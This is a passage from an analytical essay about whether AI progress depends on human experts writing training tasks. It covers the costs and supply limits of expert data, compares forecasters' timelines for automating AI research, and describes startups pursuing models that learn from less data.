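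| 1,000 for each of 50 occupations at each of 2,000 companies | 100 million | $20 billion | $200 billion |

Developers need to replace tasks as models master them. A thousand tasks may also be far too few for an occupation. Patel thinks that even a skill as narrow as turning old documents into polished Word files requires hundreds of experts. But returns can diminish quickly, and a skill learned for one occupation may help with another, so a developer might need fewer tasks than the simple multiplication suggests.

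Patel's argument is strongest for the last row. Foody similarly says that professional work requires knowing how to do a task and how a particular company does it. No developer could afford to buy separate tasks for every large company. Either the companies pay to train models on their own methods, as Mercor hopes, or the models have to learn on the job.

Developers are limited by experts' time as well as by money. At ten hours a task, 800,000 tasks take 8 million hours, about as much as Mercor's contractors would work in a year at their pace in early 2026. That is feasible overall but may not be in a particular specialty. Suppose that only 100 people in the world can reliably spot a leading model's mistakes in some branch of surgery, and each can spare ten hours a month. They can write 100 tasks a month, so the first 1,000 take ten months. If a new model comes out every three months and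 makes half of the tasks too easy, the developer needs 500 replacements each time, but the surgeons can write only 300. Higher pay might persuade them to work longer, but training more surgeons takes a long time.

The shortage of experts could get worse as models improve, because fewer people will be able to catch the models' mistakes. Reliance on experts would therefore probably slow progress most on work done at the top of each profession. Progress on ordinary office work would slow less, because many people can write tasks for it.

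Models need so many examples because they learn slowly. In "The data black hole at the center of AI", Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. He doubts that larger models will close the gap, because in the standard equation for pretraining, too few weights and too little data add separately to a model's errors. He calculates that even an infinitely large model would cut the data needed for the same performance only about tenfold. But the equation describes how well a model predicts text, not how quickly a trained model can learn a new job from the material it is given, which is the ability Greenblatt expects to improve.

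### What follows for forecasts

If models keep needing human experts to improve, forecasters should expect uneven progress. Models would improve fastest in fields where developers buy many tasks, and results on those tasks would overstate how well the models do elsewhere. A model that automated AI research would not immediately master other professions, because it would still need data from those fields. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* (2026) uses this argument against scenarios in which AI transforms the world within a year of automating its own development.

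If models can learn mostly from their own experience, the supply of experts matters much less, and forecasters should pay more attention to computing power and to how much AI research the models can do. Greenblatt expects full automation of that research to produce four or five years' worth of progress in a single year. Patel, who had long been sceptical, said Greenblatt had made a good case that such a speed-up is plausible. Greenblatt also thinks models could change the world without every profession's skills. If they were very good at designing chips, factories and robots, they could rebuild much of the economy while remaining poor at politics.

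People's views on data do not predict their forecasts very well:

| Forecaster | View of what models need | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Patel, December 2025 | Expert data for each skill until models can learn on the job | Human-level continual learning may take another 5 to 10 years |
| Greenblatt, 2026 | More expert data helps only modestly | AI research automated around 2030 or 2031, and people outperformed at every job around 2033 |
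| Schulman, September 2026 | People to specify what they want | AI better than top experts at all computer-based work in 3 to 4 years |
| Millidge, September 2026 | Large amounts of good data | The same in about 5 years, but later in neglected fields |
| O'Neill, September 2026 | Continual learning and the ability to handle very long contexts | The same in 5 to 10 years |

These forecasts are for different things, so their dates are not directly comparable. Millidge attributes recent progress mainly to data, but he still expects AI to surpass top experts at nearly all computer-based work by about 2031. He makes an exception for fields that models could learn in principle but that nobody devotes the necessary computing power to. He thinks dependence on data delays particular fields much more than it delays AI as a whole.

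Recent evidence on the speed of progress is mixed. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, studied how much AI is accelerating research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports METR's conclusion that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's contribution to research probably accounts for most of the increase. It found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic removed that analysis from the public version, so outsiders can't check whether METR considered a shortage of expert data.

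Ramez Naam is more cautious in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He compared popular forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI, and found that models handle much shorter tasks in real work than the forecasts imply. At OpenAI, the length of task that models complete 80% of the time also grew much more slowly from June to October than forecast. These results would be expected if models do best on work that resembles their training, but messy instructions and missing information could produce the same gap even if the models had no shortage of expert data.

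### Bets on learning without so many people

Some investors are backing companies that hope to make much of this data unnecessary. The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns* describes Flapping Airplanes, which raised $180 million in January 2026 and says people learn with 100,000 to a million times less data than current models. It also describes Core Automation, whose founder, Jerry Tworek, was seeking $500 million to $1 billion. Tworek, a former senior researcher at OpenAI, wants models that need 100 times less data and learn continuously from experience. He says he left OpenAI because such fundamental research was no longer a priority there.

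David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence and Richard Sutton's Oak Lab are also betting on learning from experience. Sutton goes further than most and, according to Sequoia Capital, calls even synthetic data "a big mistake". He thinks the world is so much more complex than any simulator that an agent must keep updating what it knows. But a model that keeps learning tends to lose older abilities. O'Neill said in September 2026 that this happens after several hundred small updates with imitation and some related methods. RL preserves older abilities better but adds less new knowledge. Sutton says the problem is "totally curable" with methods he and his co-founder have developed.

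These investments are modest beside what developers pay for expert work. Flapping Airplanes' $180 million is less than two months of Mercor's average billings in the first half of 2026, and Flapping Airplanes has to make it last much longer. The investment also doesn't mean that its backers expect the company to succeed. Mint puts the company's valuation at $1.5 billion. If success would make it worth $150 billion, a 1% chance would be enough to justify that price, ignoring the wait and the need to raise more money. Ashu Garg, an investor at Foundation Capital, expects the vast majority of such research companies to achieve small improvements at best.

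Some new research companies still see a use for human data. Reflection AI, which raised $2 billion in October 2025, and Thinking Machines are both customers of Mercor.

Anthropic is making a much larger bet on AI that improves AI. Its prospectus calls this plan "closing the loop" and warns that the company could lose to rivals if the plan fails. Anthropic has also discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year, so the plan may not mean that it expects to need fewer experts. A developer can easily automate research and buy expert data at the same time, because the data improves the products that fund research, and automated researchers might later find ways to manage with less of it.

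The plan also requires human-built tasks. Greenblatt suggests putting a subtle bug into a training program, asking the model to find it, and using a rubric to check that it found the right one. A developer's own researchers could write such tasks, or have a model write them. Lawyers and doctors would not be much help with this, so a developer that cared only about automating research would have little reason to hire them.

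Companies that sell expert work have an interest in predicting that demand will last. When Foody announced Mercor's $750 million funding round, he wrote that demand for specialised knowledge "compounds" as models improve. Companies such as Core Automation have the opposite interest, since they are asking investors to believe that models can learn from far less data. Mercor's plans are more cautious than Foody's claim. According to 茄子, Mercor expects AI start-ups and large companies in other industries to bring in more revenue than model developers by 2028. It has also bought Deeptune, which can still sell practice software if developers need fewer experts to write the tasks.
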